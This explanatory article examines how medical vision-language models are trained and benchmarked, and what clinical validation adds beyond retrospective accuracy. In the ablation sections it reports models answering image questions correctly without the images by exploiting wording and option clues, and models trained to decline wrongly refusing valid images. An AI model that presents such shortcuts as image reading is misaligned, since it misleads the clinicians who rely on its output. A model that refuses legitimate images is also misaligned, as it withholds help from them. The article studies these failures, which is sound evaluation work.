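# What retrospective benchmark accuracy shows about medical vision-language models, and what clinical validation adds

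## Medical vision-language models and the meaning of clinical validation

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is an AI program that takes a medical image and text and replies in text. The image may be a chest radiograph, a CT scan, a photograph of a rash or a microscope slide, and the reply may be a diagnosis, an answer to a question or a draft report. Developers compare these models mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases and questions with a scoring rule. MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of chest radiographs and their reports, supplies many of the cases, and GMAI-MMBench is a large multiple-choice test covering many kinds of image. Clinical validation is the broader work of gathering evidence that a model does what its makers claim when particular clinicians use it with particular patients, and that patients are better off as a result.

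### How the models work

In *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort VLMs into four overlapping designs. Contrastive models learn to place an image and its matching text close together in a shared numerical space. Masking models learn to restore hidden parts of an image or caption, and generative models learn to produce whole texts or images piece by piece. The fourth design joins an image encoder to a pretrained language model, which is attractive in medicine because few research teams can afford to build a language model from scratch.

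MedGemma, a family of open models from Google, follows this last design. Its image encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and, as *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) describes, converts it into 256 image tokens, or about one for every square of 56 by 56 pixels. Each token is a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. The component that converts the encoder's output into this form can be simple. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (Kalpélbé, Adaambiik and Peng, 2025) describes a general-purpose model, MiniGPT-4, in which a single layer connects a fixed encoder to a fixed language model. The language model then writes its reply one word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the image tokens, the question and the words already written. The reply doesn't have to depend on the image, so if the wording of a question makes one answer likely, the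 language model can give that answer while making little use of the image.

Developers train these models by showing them images with matching text and adjusting their internal numbers to improve their predictions. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's engineers first trained the encoder further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, all but about 635,000 of them small patches of pathology slides. They then readjusted the language model to work with the changed encoder. The last stage included reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

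A chest radiograph is usually paired with the report a radiologist wrote at the time. A model trained on such pairs learns to write what radiologists write, with the same omissions, but learns little about how they reached their conclusions. *CheXthought* (2026) attempts to add this information with 103,592 written chains of reasoning from 501 radiologists in 71 countries.

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. Sometimes a prompt is enough to make them do this. *X-Ragent* (2026), which presents a chest X-ray system, tested a general-purpose model on the same images and questions with a prompt that asked for only the answer and with others that told it to reason first. Other teams train models to reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, built CheXOne on 14.7 million training samples,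 about 4.5 million of which contain reasoning. A language model wrote that reasoning after the team gave it the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report, and told it to fill in the steps between question and answer.

Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, worked in a similar way on a much smaller scale. Their teacher model received the correct labels and an instruction to write as if it had reached them independently; radiologists reviewed 100 examples and the team refined its prompts accordingly. Reinforcement learning followed. The model made four attempts at each radiograph, and the simpler of the two reward rules scored each attempt by the overlap between its labels and the recorded ones:

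J = (labels on both lists) / (labels on either list)

If the model lists pneumothorax and edema where the record lists pneumothorax and pleural effusion, J is 1/3. The rule lowers the score for a very short response and gives zero for a badly formatted one. It does not measure whether the reasoning matches the image.

The written steps are therefore poor evidence of how a model came to its answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) reviews earlier work on text-only models, which found that generated reasoning need not represent the underlying decision process. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about CheXOne. In their analyses with radiologists, its reasoning was largely factual and supported the final answers. Factual reasoning is useful in any case, because a doctor can check it against the film. However, making a model reason like an expert does not reliably raise its score. Berger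 and colleagues found that MedGemma did slightly worse with a 12-step reading protocol, which hospital specialists had helped to develop, than when told to reason in free narrative. Under one of the stricter formats, the scoring program could not read 48% of the replies.

### One radiograph, three tasks

Google's team published a radiograph alongside MedGemma's description and the radiologist's conclusion. The radiologist found a moderately large hydropneumothorax on the left (air and some fluid between the lung and the chest wall), a left lung that had not fully expanded, and several nodules in the right lung that looked very much like cancer that had spread.

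In a classification task, the model decides whether a named condition is present. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces the prompt for the next version of the model. It consists of the image, a question and an instruction to end with "Final Answer: yes" or "Final Answer: no". If the question were whether this film shows a pneumothorax (air around the lung), "yes" would receive full credit.

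Question answering allows a wider range of questions, often with a list of options. One type of question in the CheXOne tests lists four findings, and the model must pick the one that is absent. On this film, such a question could show that a model had overlooked the fluid, but a question about which side the air was on would not.

In report drafting, the model selects which findings to mention. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) quotes a typical prompt, used for CheXOne, that gives the reason for the examination and requests a findings section. In the published example, MedGemma's prompt requested only a succinct description. The output described "a large left pneumothorax with a chest tube in place", a possible nodule in the right upper lobe, a normal heart and no edema. It was right about the pneumothorax, but it omitted the fluid and reduced several highly suspicious nodules to one possible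 nodule. A benchmark that tested only for pneumothorax would count this output as a success, even though the nodules may well matter more for this patient.

The radiologist's conclusion is the reference standard in this example, the answer the model is graded against. A panel's verdict, a CT scan or a biopsy can also serve as the reference standard, and for the nodules, a CT scan or biopsy would be more convincing than a second look at the same film. Written reports also leave things out. The radiologist's conclusion does not mention a chest tube, so a grader who had only that text could not tell whether the tube MedGemma reported was in the image.

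### What the scores measure

Suppose a model answers yes or no to whether each of 1,000 radiographs shows a pneumothorax, and 100 of them do according to the reference standard. The counts below are invented.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Model answers no | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. It sounds better than it is, since a program that answered "no" every time would reach 90% and find nobody. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, 80 / 100 or 80%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves unflagged, 855 / 900 or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that really have the disease, 80 / 125 or 64%, and it falls as the disease becomes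 rarer even if sensitivity and specificity hold steady. Many papers on VLMs report F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Here it comes to 0.71. The "macro" F1 in benchmark tables is the average of the F1 scores for several conditions.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the model attached "90% sure" to each of its 125 positive answers, it would be badly overconfident, because only 64% of them are correct. Many VLM evaluations cannot test calibration. MedGemma 1.5 produced text without probabilities, so Google's team scored its scan readings as yes or no. With only yes-or-no answers, a hospital also has no threshold to lower if it would accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. The image encoder on its own does give graded scores, which are usually evaluated by the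 area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen film with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it. MedGemma's encoder reached an AUC of 0.862 for pneumothorax.

All of these figures depend on the reference standard and on which cases count. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter model has two published macro F1 scores for the same five conditions on MIMIC-CXR, 88.9 and 40.5 out of 100. For the higher score, the evaluators used labels that radiologists had checked and left out any condition that was uncertain or that the report did not mention. For the lower score, they used the original labels and counted uncertain and unmentioned conditions as absent. The two test sets also contain different patients, so the labelling rules cannot be assumed to explain the whole gap. They probably explain much of it, because leaving out unmentioned conditions removes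 many of the disease-free cases on which a model could give a false positive.

### Which patients, and for what use

A retrospective evaluation uses cases collected before the test was planned, with answers already on record. A prospective evaluation follows a plan fixed in advance and includes patients as they arrive. Validation is internal if the patients come from an institution that also supplied training data, and external if they come from one that did not. These two distinctions are independent, so a test on old records from a hospital that supplied no training data is both external and retrospective.

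Thirunavukarasu and colleagues describe external validation more loosely, as testing on data the model has not been exposed to. A held-out part of MIMIC-CXR might qualify under that description, although it comes from the same scanners and reporting habits as the training films. The stricter definition, which requires data from another institution, is more informative, but one outside hospital may not represent another. Berger and colleagues trained their model on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on films from Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reinforcement learning raised the Stanford score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%.

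Whether a test is relevant depends on the model's intended use, meaning the stated task, patients, setting and user for which it is to be trusted. "Interprets chest X-rays" is too vague to test. With "marks possible pneumothorax on intensive-care films so that a radiologist reads those first", an evaluator knows which patients to recruit and what the consequences of a missed case would be. VLMs fit this scheme badly because regulators classify medical software by specific functions, as Thirunavukarasu and colleagues point out, whereas a single VLM can move from reading an image to drafting a report to advising on a decision. Some developers leave the intended use for others to define. Google, for example, presents MedGemma 1.5 as a starting point for developers and states that it is not meant for deployment without clinical fine-tuning. Its published scores therefore describe a component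 whose patients and user have not yet been defined.

### From a test score to a patient's benefit

Radiology faced this problem with every new kind of scanner, long before VLMs. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the evidence for an imaging technique in six levels. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted these levels to AI software. The right-hand column below applies the levels to a model that flags pneumothorax.

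| Level | What a study has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The images are good enough and the software works | The program returns a readable answer for every film |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Answers agree with the reference standard | The model flags films with a pneumothorax and leaves the others alone |
| 3. Effect on diagnosis | Doctors reach different or better diagnoses | A radiologist finds a pneumothorax that they would have missed |
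| 4. Effect on treatment | Patient management changes | The patient gets a chest drain sooner |
| 5. Patient outcome | Patients live longer or better | Fewer patients die or suffer complications |
| 6. Value to society | The benefit justifies the cost | Each year of healthy life gained comes at an acceptable price |

Success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. The published radiograph shows why it is not sufficient. If the patient did have a chest tube, as MedGemma wrote, the treating team almost certainly knew about the pneumothorax already, so the model's answer would be correct at level 2 but change nothing at level 3. Pointing out the nodules could matter a great deal, but only if the radiologist would otherwise have missed them, the finding led to a different treatment, and that treatment helped.

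A benchmark score is level 2 evidence. It measures how accurately a model working alone answers questions that somebody else has chosen about recorded cases. One radiologist compared MedGemma's draft reports with the originals for 306 archived cases from MIMIC-CXR and judged that 81% of the drafts would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one. This is an expert's opinion of the drafts' quality. It resembles level 4 evidence, but nobody's treatment depended on the drafts, and the radiologist knew which reports came from the model. The question for medical VLMs as a whole is which levels a benchmark score supports and what kind of study it takes to establish the rest.

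Products already on sale have the same gap in their evidence. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 173 radiology AI products certified for the European market, using literature up to March 2023. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed paper. Of the 421 papers published since an earlier review in 2020, 57% addressed accuracy, about 24% addressed any of levels 3 to 6, and 16% had a prospective design. The products were image-analysis tools that predate current VLMs. Two large breast-screening trials, mentioned in the review, came out too late to be included.

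Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that the level of evidence a product needs depends on its intended use. For software that takes over a measurement from a radiologist, they say, accuracy may be enough, and further trials would mainly raise the price. That argument works when the output is one number whose use everybody already understands. It is much weaker for a draft report, because a radiologist has to read, correct and sign it, and its effect on the patient depends on which errors the radiologist catches.

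## How the public benchmarks are built and scored

### MIMIC-CXR and its labels

All the images in MIMIC-CXR come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, describe how they identified every patient who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest radiographs from the same years. This gave them 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients. Each examination includes the report that a radiologist dictated as part of routine care. About a third of the images come from portable machines, which hospitals use mostly for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room.

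To hide the patients' identities, the team replaced record numbers with random ones and moved each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200, keeping the order of events. Software covered identifying text on the images with black boxes and replaced names in the reports with underscores. In a manual check of 2,238 reports, the software had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words and numbers. The team also removed the block of clinical information that the hospital's system had added to each report. The radiologist writing a report had seen a summary of the patient's condition and could open earlier films, so the report may contain conclusions that nobody could draw from the image alone.

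The archive contains no list of diagnoses. A companion paper, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), added 14 labels, such as pneumonia, edema and "no finding", using two programs that analyze only the report text, not the image. One of them, CheXpert, searches the text for each condition, including synonyms and abbreviations. It uses the surrounding words to mark each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then combines the mentions of each condition into one label. A condition that the text does not mention gets a blank. For 83% of the reports, the programs used only the "impression", the radiologist's short summary at the end.

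This labeling can be rough. In one published example, the radiologist wrote that shadows at the lung bases could be atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) but that infection could not be excluded, and the software recorded both atelectasis and pneumonia as uncertain. The radiologist also wrote "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion", which the software recorded as a definite effusion.

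The CheXpert software marked pneumonia as uncertain in 17,789 examinations and as positive in only 15,769. The rule for counting uncertain labels, which differs between MedGemma's two published scores, can therefore affect many films. The software is also poor at recognizing uncertainty. Measured against a radiologist's hand labels for 687 reports, its F1 was 0.956 for finding any mention of pneumonia but 0.473 for recognizing that the mention was uncertain.

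Blanks are harder to interpret. *CLEAR* (2025), which proposes a different labelling scheme, points out that "unmentioned" overlaps heavily with "negative" because radiologists often don't write down what is normal. But they also leave out some abnormalities. For *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), Olatunji, Yao and colleagues gave 1,000 chest X-ray examinations to one group of radiologists and the matching reports to another. In 24% of cases, the report readers recorded a normal examination where the image readers had found something abnormal. The image readers saw 121 enlarged hearts, and the report readers recorded only 11% of them. Most of the omissions were things the treating doctors already knew about or could do nothing about, such as wires and catheters, age-related changes in the spine, or a finding that had not changed since the previous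 X-ray.

References to earlier films cause errors in the other direction. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 examinations at Stanford. Five radiologists voted on each image, and another radiologist labelled the report's impression without seeing the image. One report mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema", which counts as positive for edema, but the five radiologists looking at that single film saw none. For pleural effusion, 65 examinations were positive by report and negative by image. The study somewhat overstates the mismatch for broad categories, because the radiologist labelling the reports was told to mark only the most specific condition and leave "lung opacity" blank if edema was present.

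Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, showed two radiologists 120 MIMIC-CXR images, 20 from each of six categories. One agreed with 52% of the labels and the other with 59%. Agreement was 85% and 80% for "no finding" but only 30% and 40% for pneumothorax. In most of the disputed cases the original report supported the radiologists, so the labelling software had probably misread it. One image is labelled positive for pneumonia although its report reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". A model that reads a mislabelled image correctly will often be marked wrong. Because the sample had equal numbers from each category, the agreement percentages do not give the error rate of the whole archive, and the two radiologists disagreed with each other on 20% of the images.

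Random label errors lower every model's score by a similar amount and may leave the ranking intact. Systematic errors are worse for comparing models, because a model trained on labels from the software that labeled the benchmark can learn to reproduce that software's errors and score higher for it.

The official test set contains 3,269 examinations from only 293 patients, about 11 each. Repeated films of one patient tend to look alike, so the set holds less information than it would if every examination came from a different patient. Johnson and colleagues built it around the patients whose reports the radiologist had labelled by hand, and they had picked those reports to cover every condition. As a result, 89% of the test examinations have a finding, compared with 77% of the training examinations.

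### Labels from a panel of radiologists

A more expensive remedy is to have experts look at the images. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) did this for a benchmark of 200 chest radiograph examinations, which Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) describe in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. Language models first read 13,735 reports and proposed labels from a list of 12 findings. The team then sampled 1,000 examinations and recruited 17 chest radiologists from four countries. Three radiologists checked each examination's proposed labels against the images and answered "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". At least two of the three chose "agree all" for 381 examinations. The team picked 200 of these, favoring rare findings and patients with several findings. It published 100 and kept the other 100 secret so that developers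 cannot train on them.

The usual measure of agreement between readers is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The radiologists' kappa was 0.622 on whether the proposed labels were right. If two readers each say "agree" half the time, they will match on 50% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.622 means they match on about 81%. Kappa was above 0.7 for nine of the 12 findings. Airspace opacity, by far the most common finding, was the clear exception, with a kappa of 0.484. It is a whitening of the lung that can mean pneumonia, bleeding or collapse.

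These figures may overstate how well the radiologists did, because Wei and colleagues compared each of them with a majority vote that included their own vote. The figures also cover all 1,000 candidate examinations, before the team discarded those without a clear majority for the proposed labels. The final 200 therefore have more trustworthy answers than MIMIC-CXR, but they leave out many of the films on which experts differ, where a hospital might most want help. The radiologists saw the proposed labels before they answered, which could have swayed them, although the majority did not fully accept the proposed labels for 619 of the 1,000 examinations.

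The benchmarks with good labels are smaller. If a model gets 80 of 100 films right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is too wide to tell two decent models apart.

### GMAI-MMBench and the multiple-choice format

*GMAI-MMBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) draws on 284 existing datasets that cover 38 kinds of image, 18 tasks and 18 hospital departments. Other researchers had made most of these datasets to train programs that classify an image, find an object in it or trace its outline, so each image already came with an answer. The team used software to turn these answers into questions, had people check them, and kept about 26,000. In an invented example, a retinal photograph labelled "moderate diabetic retinopathy" could become a question about the severity of the disease, with "moderate" as the correct option and other grades as the wrong ones. Some questions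 concern the whole image and others a marked region.

Random guessing scores 25.94% on the test questions. The best of the 50 models in the original study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 53.96%. Li, Su and colleagues reported 62.43% for a specialized medical model in *GMAI-VL & GMAI-VL-5.5M* (November 2024). *Sage-Med* (November 2026) reported 71.26% for a larger medical model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, ahead of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

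Chance has little to do with a rise of 17 points. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.54 and n = 26,000, the margin of error is 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat larger because the test portion is smaller than the whole and questions from the same source dataset resemble one another. But more questions of the same type would not make the score much more informative, because the main doubt is about what the score measures.

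Part of the score comes from lucky guesses. If each model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, GPT-4o's 53.96% would correspond to knowing about 38% of the answers, and Sage-Med's 71.26% to knowing about 61%. This correction is rough because real models also rule out unlikely options.

Some scores reflect whether a model answers at all. MedVInT, an early medical model, got 1.96%, far below random guessing, and Claude 3 Opus got 1.61% on one task where guessing yields 38%. Chen and colleagues list refusals and irrelevant replies among the causes of error, and these probably explain both scores. A model that refuses to answer is useless to a hospital, but its refusals don't show whether it can read the image.

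The overall figure also averages very different tasks. GPT-4o scored 61% on diagnosing diseases, 34% on grading their severity (guessing would have given 32%), and slightly below chance on recognizing what a surgeon was doing. Each task's weight in the total depends on how many questions the team could make for it, not on how often doctors face it. *Sage-Med* finds a similar spread between benchmarks. Its 68 multimodal models averaged 63% on five broad collections of image questions, including GMAI-MMBench, but 40% on 15 collections that each focus on one kind of image or body region.

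Training data may account for some of the progress since 2024. Li and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the benchmark, trained their model on material from 219 specialized imaging datasets, many of them public. The benchmark draws on the same kind of source. Even if no test image was in the training data, a model that has seen thousands of images from one collection can learn how that collection's annotators distinguished "mild" from "moderate". *Sage-Med* acknowledges the risk that training and test data overlap, and warns that widely used medical benchmarks contain wrong reference answers and questions that a model can answer without the image.

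The form of the question also affects scores. *MMBU* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested models with newly written questions about the same GMAI-MMBench images, and scores changed more for some models than for others. On the Bones and Joints benchmark, which covers orthopedic medicine, models did markedly better on structured questions than on open ones. A list of options narrows the diagnoses a model has to consider, and nobody supplies that list in the clinic. But the gap doesn't measure this effect alone, because open questions often ask for more than structured ones and are harder to mark. A program can check which option a model chose, but marking a free answer requires someone to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing.

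### Scoring a written report

This problem is greatest for draft reports, where both the reference and the model's answer may run to several sentences. Radiologists cannot read every draft from every model, so developers rely on automatic metrics that compare the draft with the original report. The four main approaches can give very different verdicts on the same error. Take this invented pair:

- Reference: "Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax."
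- Draft: "Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax."

The draft puts the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, which could be dangerous if a doctor relied on it to place a drain.

**Word overlap.** Each version has six words, and five of them match, as do three of the five pairs of neighboring words. BLEU-2, a metric from machine translation, combines the two fractions into √(5/6 × 3/5) = 0.71. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, which here is five words out of six, or 0.83. Both scores are high because "left" counts no more than any other word. A correct draft that read "Small amount of fluid in the left pleural space, pneumothorax absent" would have a ROUGE-L of only 0.47, well below the dangerous draft's score.

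**Label agreement.** A program such as CheXbert fills in the 14 MIMIC-CXR labels for both texts. Both are labeled positive for pleural effusion and negative for pneumothorax, so the draft gets a perfect score. The labels don't record left or right. A common version of the metric counts only five of the conditions, excluding pneumothorax.

**Entity matching.** RadGraph-F1 uses a program that identifies the clinical terms in a text and how they relate to one another. In a simplified count, the reference contains five terms: "small", "left", "pleural", "effusion" and an absent "pneumothorax". The draft also has five terms, and four of them match, so F1 is 0.80. The metric counts the wrong side as only one small error among several matches. It also depends on wording, so "fluid" would not match "effusion".

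**Model judges.** Metrics such as GREEN and CRIMSON use a language model to compare the two texts and list the matching findings and the errors. The model can recognize a paraphrase and can treat a finding on the wrong side as a serious error. If the score were the number of matching findings divided by the number of matching findings plus serious errors, the draft would get 1/2, with credit for the absent pneumothorax and an error for the effusion. CRIMSON ignores normal findings by design, so it would give the draft no credit for the pneumothorax. Scores from these metrics may also change if a different language model is used as the judge.

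RadCliQ, which many developers use, merges several metrics into a single number, but that number still depends on wording, as *Reporting Practice Matters* showed in September 2026. The study used a language model to rewrite reference reports in 12 ways that radiologists might have chosen. One rewrite trimmed the list of normal findings, another put the text under headings, and others swapped synonyms or changed the amount of anatomical detail. A second step rejected rewrites that altered the clinical content. Thirteen radiologists then examined 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found that only six pairs had a discrepancy that could change a patient's treatment.

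The researchers scored the same drafts from nine models against the original and rewritten references, on four collections of chest radiographs. When they scored the MIMIC-CXR drafts with RadCliQ, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third under the original references. After the rewrite that shortened the normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Across all 12 rewrites, CheXOne was clearly ahead of Libra in six, Libra was clearly ahead in two, and the two tied in the other four.

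The cause can be a small change in wording. One rewrite merged separate statements about the heart and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) into a remark on the "cardiomediastinal" outline. On one of the four collections, a model called MedVersa used that word in 60% of its drafts and gained from the change, while MedGemma used it in fewer than 1% and lost. In another case, a draft missed an old scar in the lung but correctly described the normal lining of the chest. It scored 0.833 on GREEN against the original reference and 0 against a version that summarized the normal findings more generally.

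RadGraph-F1 scores changed the most on average when reports were rewritten, and CRIMSON scores changed the least. Rankings by CRIMSON and by CheXbert's labels had hardly any statistically clear reversals, but stability alone doesn't prove that a metric is good. CheXbert's labels are stable partly because they discard so much detail, including which side the effusion is on. CRIMSON looks like the better compromise, although its scores still shifted noticeably when the rewrite dropped normal findings or moved text between sections. The effect of moving text is partly an artifact, because the study scored only the findings section and a finding moved elsewhere would count as missing.

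Small differences on report benchmarks therefore mean little. *Sage-Med*, for instance, scores its model's chest X-ray reports with RaTEScore, another metric based on clinical terms. On one collection, the model scored 53.20%, the highest of the 13 models compared, and the runner-up scored 53.10%. A gap of a tenth of a point could easily arise because one model's phrasing is closer to that of the hospital's radiologists. *Reporting Practice Matters* recommends scoring each draft against several equivalent references and publishing how much the ranking changes. It also notes that sensitivity to style can be useful, since a hospital that wants drafts in its own format has reason to test against its own reports.

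### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful, and for some purposes they are the only suitable option. Their first advantage is that they save time and labor. The RSNA panel needed 3,000 individual readings to produce 200 cases, but a developer can now test a new model on the public half in an afternoon, with no further work from radiologists. A trial with patients has to start again for each model, and the developer may have replaced the model twice by the time the trial ends.

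The test is also the same for everyone. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024), a review of the field, credits MIMIC-CXR's official split into training and test data with making report-writing models easy to compare. Other teams can rerun the test and correct mistakes. The criticisms above depend on this openness, because outsiders needed access to the reports and several of the models to show that wording changes the rankings.

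Benchmarks also allow broader comparisons than would be practical in a clinic. *Sage-Med* compares 78 models on 238 tasks. Its 22 specialized medical models scored lower on average than 29 general-purpose ones on 43 of 45 public benchmarks, although medical training might be expected to give them an advantage. Flaws in a few benchmarks probably don't explain such a consistent result, but the general-purpose models may have had more of the public test material in their training data.

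Benchmark results are most convincing when a model fails. A high score can come from reading images well, from familiar labels or from a matching style, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A very low score on a task that the model would have to perform in use has fewer possible explanations. One test in *Sage-Med* required models to draw a box around the part of an image that the question asked about. No medical model scored above 5.65%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol reached 64.25%. A hospital that wants software to point to abnormalities can rule out those medical models without testing them on patients, but it should first check a sample of the failures for wrong labels or answers that the scoring program could not read.

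## Tests that remove or change the image

Researchers can change the input to test whether a model reads the images or works out the answers from the questions. In an ablation, they ask the same questions without the images. If accuracy barely falls, the model could have reached most of its correct answers without the images, so its original score is not evidence that it can read them.

The comparison also needs the score expected from random guessing. Suppose a model answers 70% of five-option questions correctly with the image and 50% without it. Guessing would give 20%, so the text adds 30 points and the image adds another 20. The questions the model answers correctly both with and without the image can't show whether it used the image, since the text and the image may both point to the same answer.

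### Removing the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models several such tests. Each question came from a case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) or the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and combined a short clinical description with one or more images. The team also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

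| Model | NEJM, image / no image | JAMA, image / no image | 175 image-dependent questions, image / no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89 / 67.56 | 86.59 / 82.91 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95 / 65.01 | 84.84 / 74.93 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.89 / 67.03 | 84.75 / 82.65 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90 / 37.28 | 69.94 / 68.89 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

Without the images, GPT-5's score fell by 13 points on NEJM but by less than 4 on JAMA. Its JAMA score therefore mostly reflects how well it uses the written case history. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues also judged that the JAMA questions take a lot of reasoning but can usually be solved from the text alone.

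GPT-5 correctly answered 66 of the 175 image-dependent questions without seeing the images, while blind guessing would get about 35. This result is more surprising because the text often contains only "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. In one case the options were carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria, and GPT-5 correctly chose dermatomyositis. That disease causes a distinctive rash, which makes it a likely answer to a question based on a picture. The model may also have memorized the published question.

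GPT-4o's 3.4% has a different cause. It usually refused to answer, which is the right response to a missing image. Refusals also make a model look more dependent on images than it is. GPT-4o fell 30 points on NEJM but only one point on JAMA, and refusals may account for part of the NEJM drop.

Two models with similar scores can differ greatly in how much they rely on the image. *PathoJev* (2026) presents a pathology model in two sizes, which scored 94.6% and 95.1% on the PathVQA benchmark. Without images, the smaller one fell to 62.1%, but the larger one still scored 86.2%. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested models on Polish medical examination questions with the image, the question, or both removed. Models generally did better without the image than without the question, and they beat chance even with only the answer options.

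Ordinary training does little to discourage this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that reads the image with the best possible model that ignores it. A model's loss is the penalty it receives in training for giving the right answer a low probability. The average difference in loss between the two models is

L(ignores image) − L(reads image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

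Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is available, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains when the image V is available too. Suppose 95% of the films in a training collection show no pneumothorax. H(A | Q) is then only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if half the films showed one. A model that ignores the film and relies on how common each answer is loses at most 0.29 bits per question, so training does little to make it use the image. Training sets also rarely include missing or mismatched images, so the model gets little training in declining to answer when the image is missing or wrong.

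Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with refusal as the correct answer. Across 15 trained models, the rate of answering as if a blank or wrong image were the right one fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the added examples also made models sometimes refuse valid images. One model, trained four times with different random starting points, wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25% of them.

### Clues in the options and the wording

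To find out how models reached correct answers on the 175 questions, Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options. GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign that models rely on the order of the options. This evidence is weak because the fall amounts to ten questions, o4-mini's score did not change, and GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after the same shuffle when it had the images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may be random variation, and the losses could be too.

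Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. The team swapped one, two, three and then all four of them for options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell step by step from 37.7% to 20.0%, the chance level. The original set of options must therefore have contained the clue. Perhaps the model remembered the set, or question writers choose wrong options that give away the right one. With images, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the image makes unrelated diseases easy to rule out.

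Small changes in wording can affect accuracy even when the image is present. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) showed four small open models 50 chest radiographs with pneumonia and 50 without. MedGemma got 56% right when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 75% when the team reversed them. Together with the published F1 scores (21 and 67 out of 100), these accuracies imply that the model raised no false alarms with either order, but that its sensitivity was 12% (6 of the 50 pneumonias) with the first order and 50% (25 of 50) with the second.

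Gemma, the general-purpose model on which MedGemma is based, refused to answer 84 of 100 times when asked simply whether the image contained pneumonia, but never when asked whether the image was normal. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, scored exactly 50% with each of the six wordings. Its F1 scores imply that it answered yes for every film under four wordings and no for every film under the other two.

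McLaughlin and colleagues then tested whether the questions understated the models' knowledge. They asked each model to describe the image freely and had GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from the description. This helped on moderately difficult tasks, but results on the hardest ones remained poor. The tested models have only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. But for models of this size, an accuracy figure from a single prompt is hard to interpret, and developers who try several prompts and publish the best result will overstate the accuracy a hospital would get.

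### Descriptions of images that do not exist

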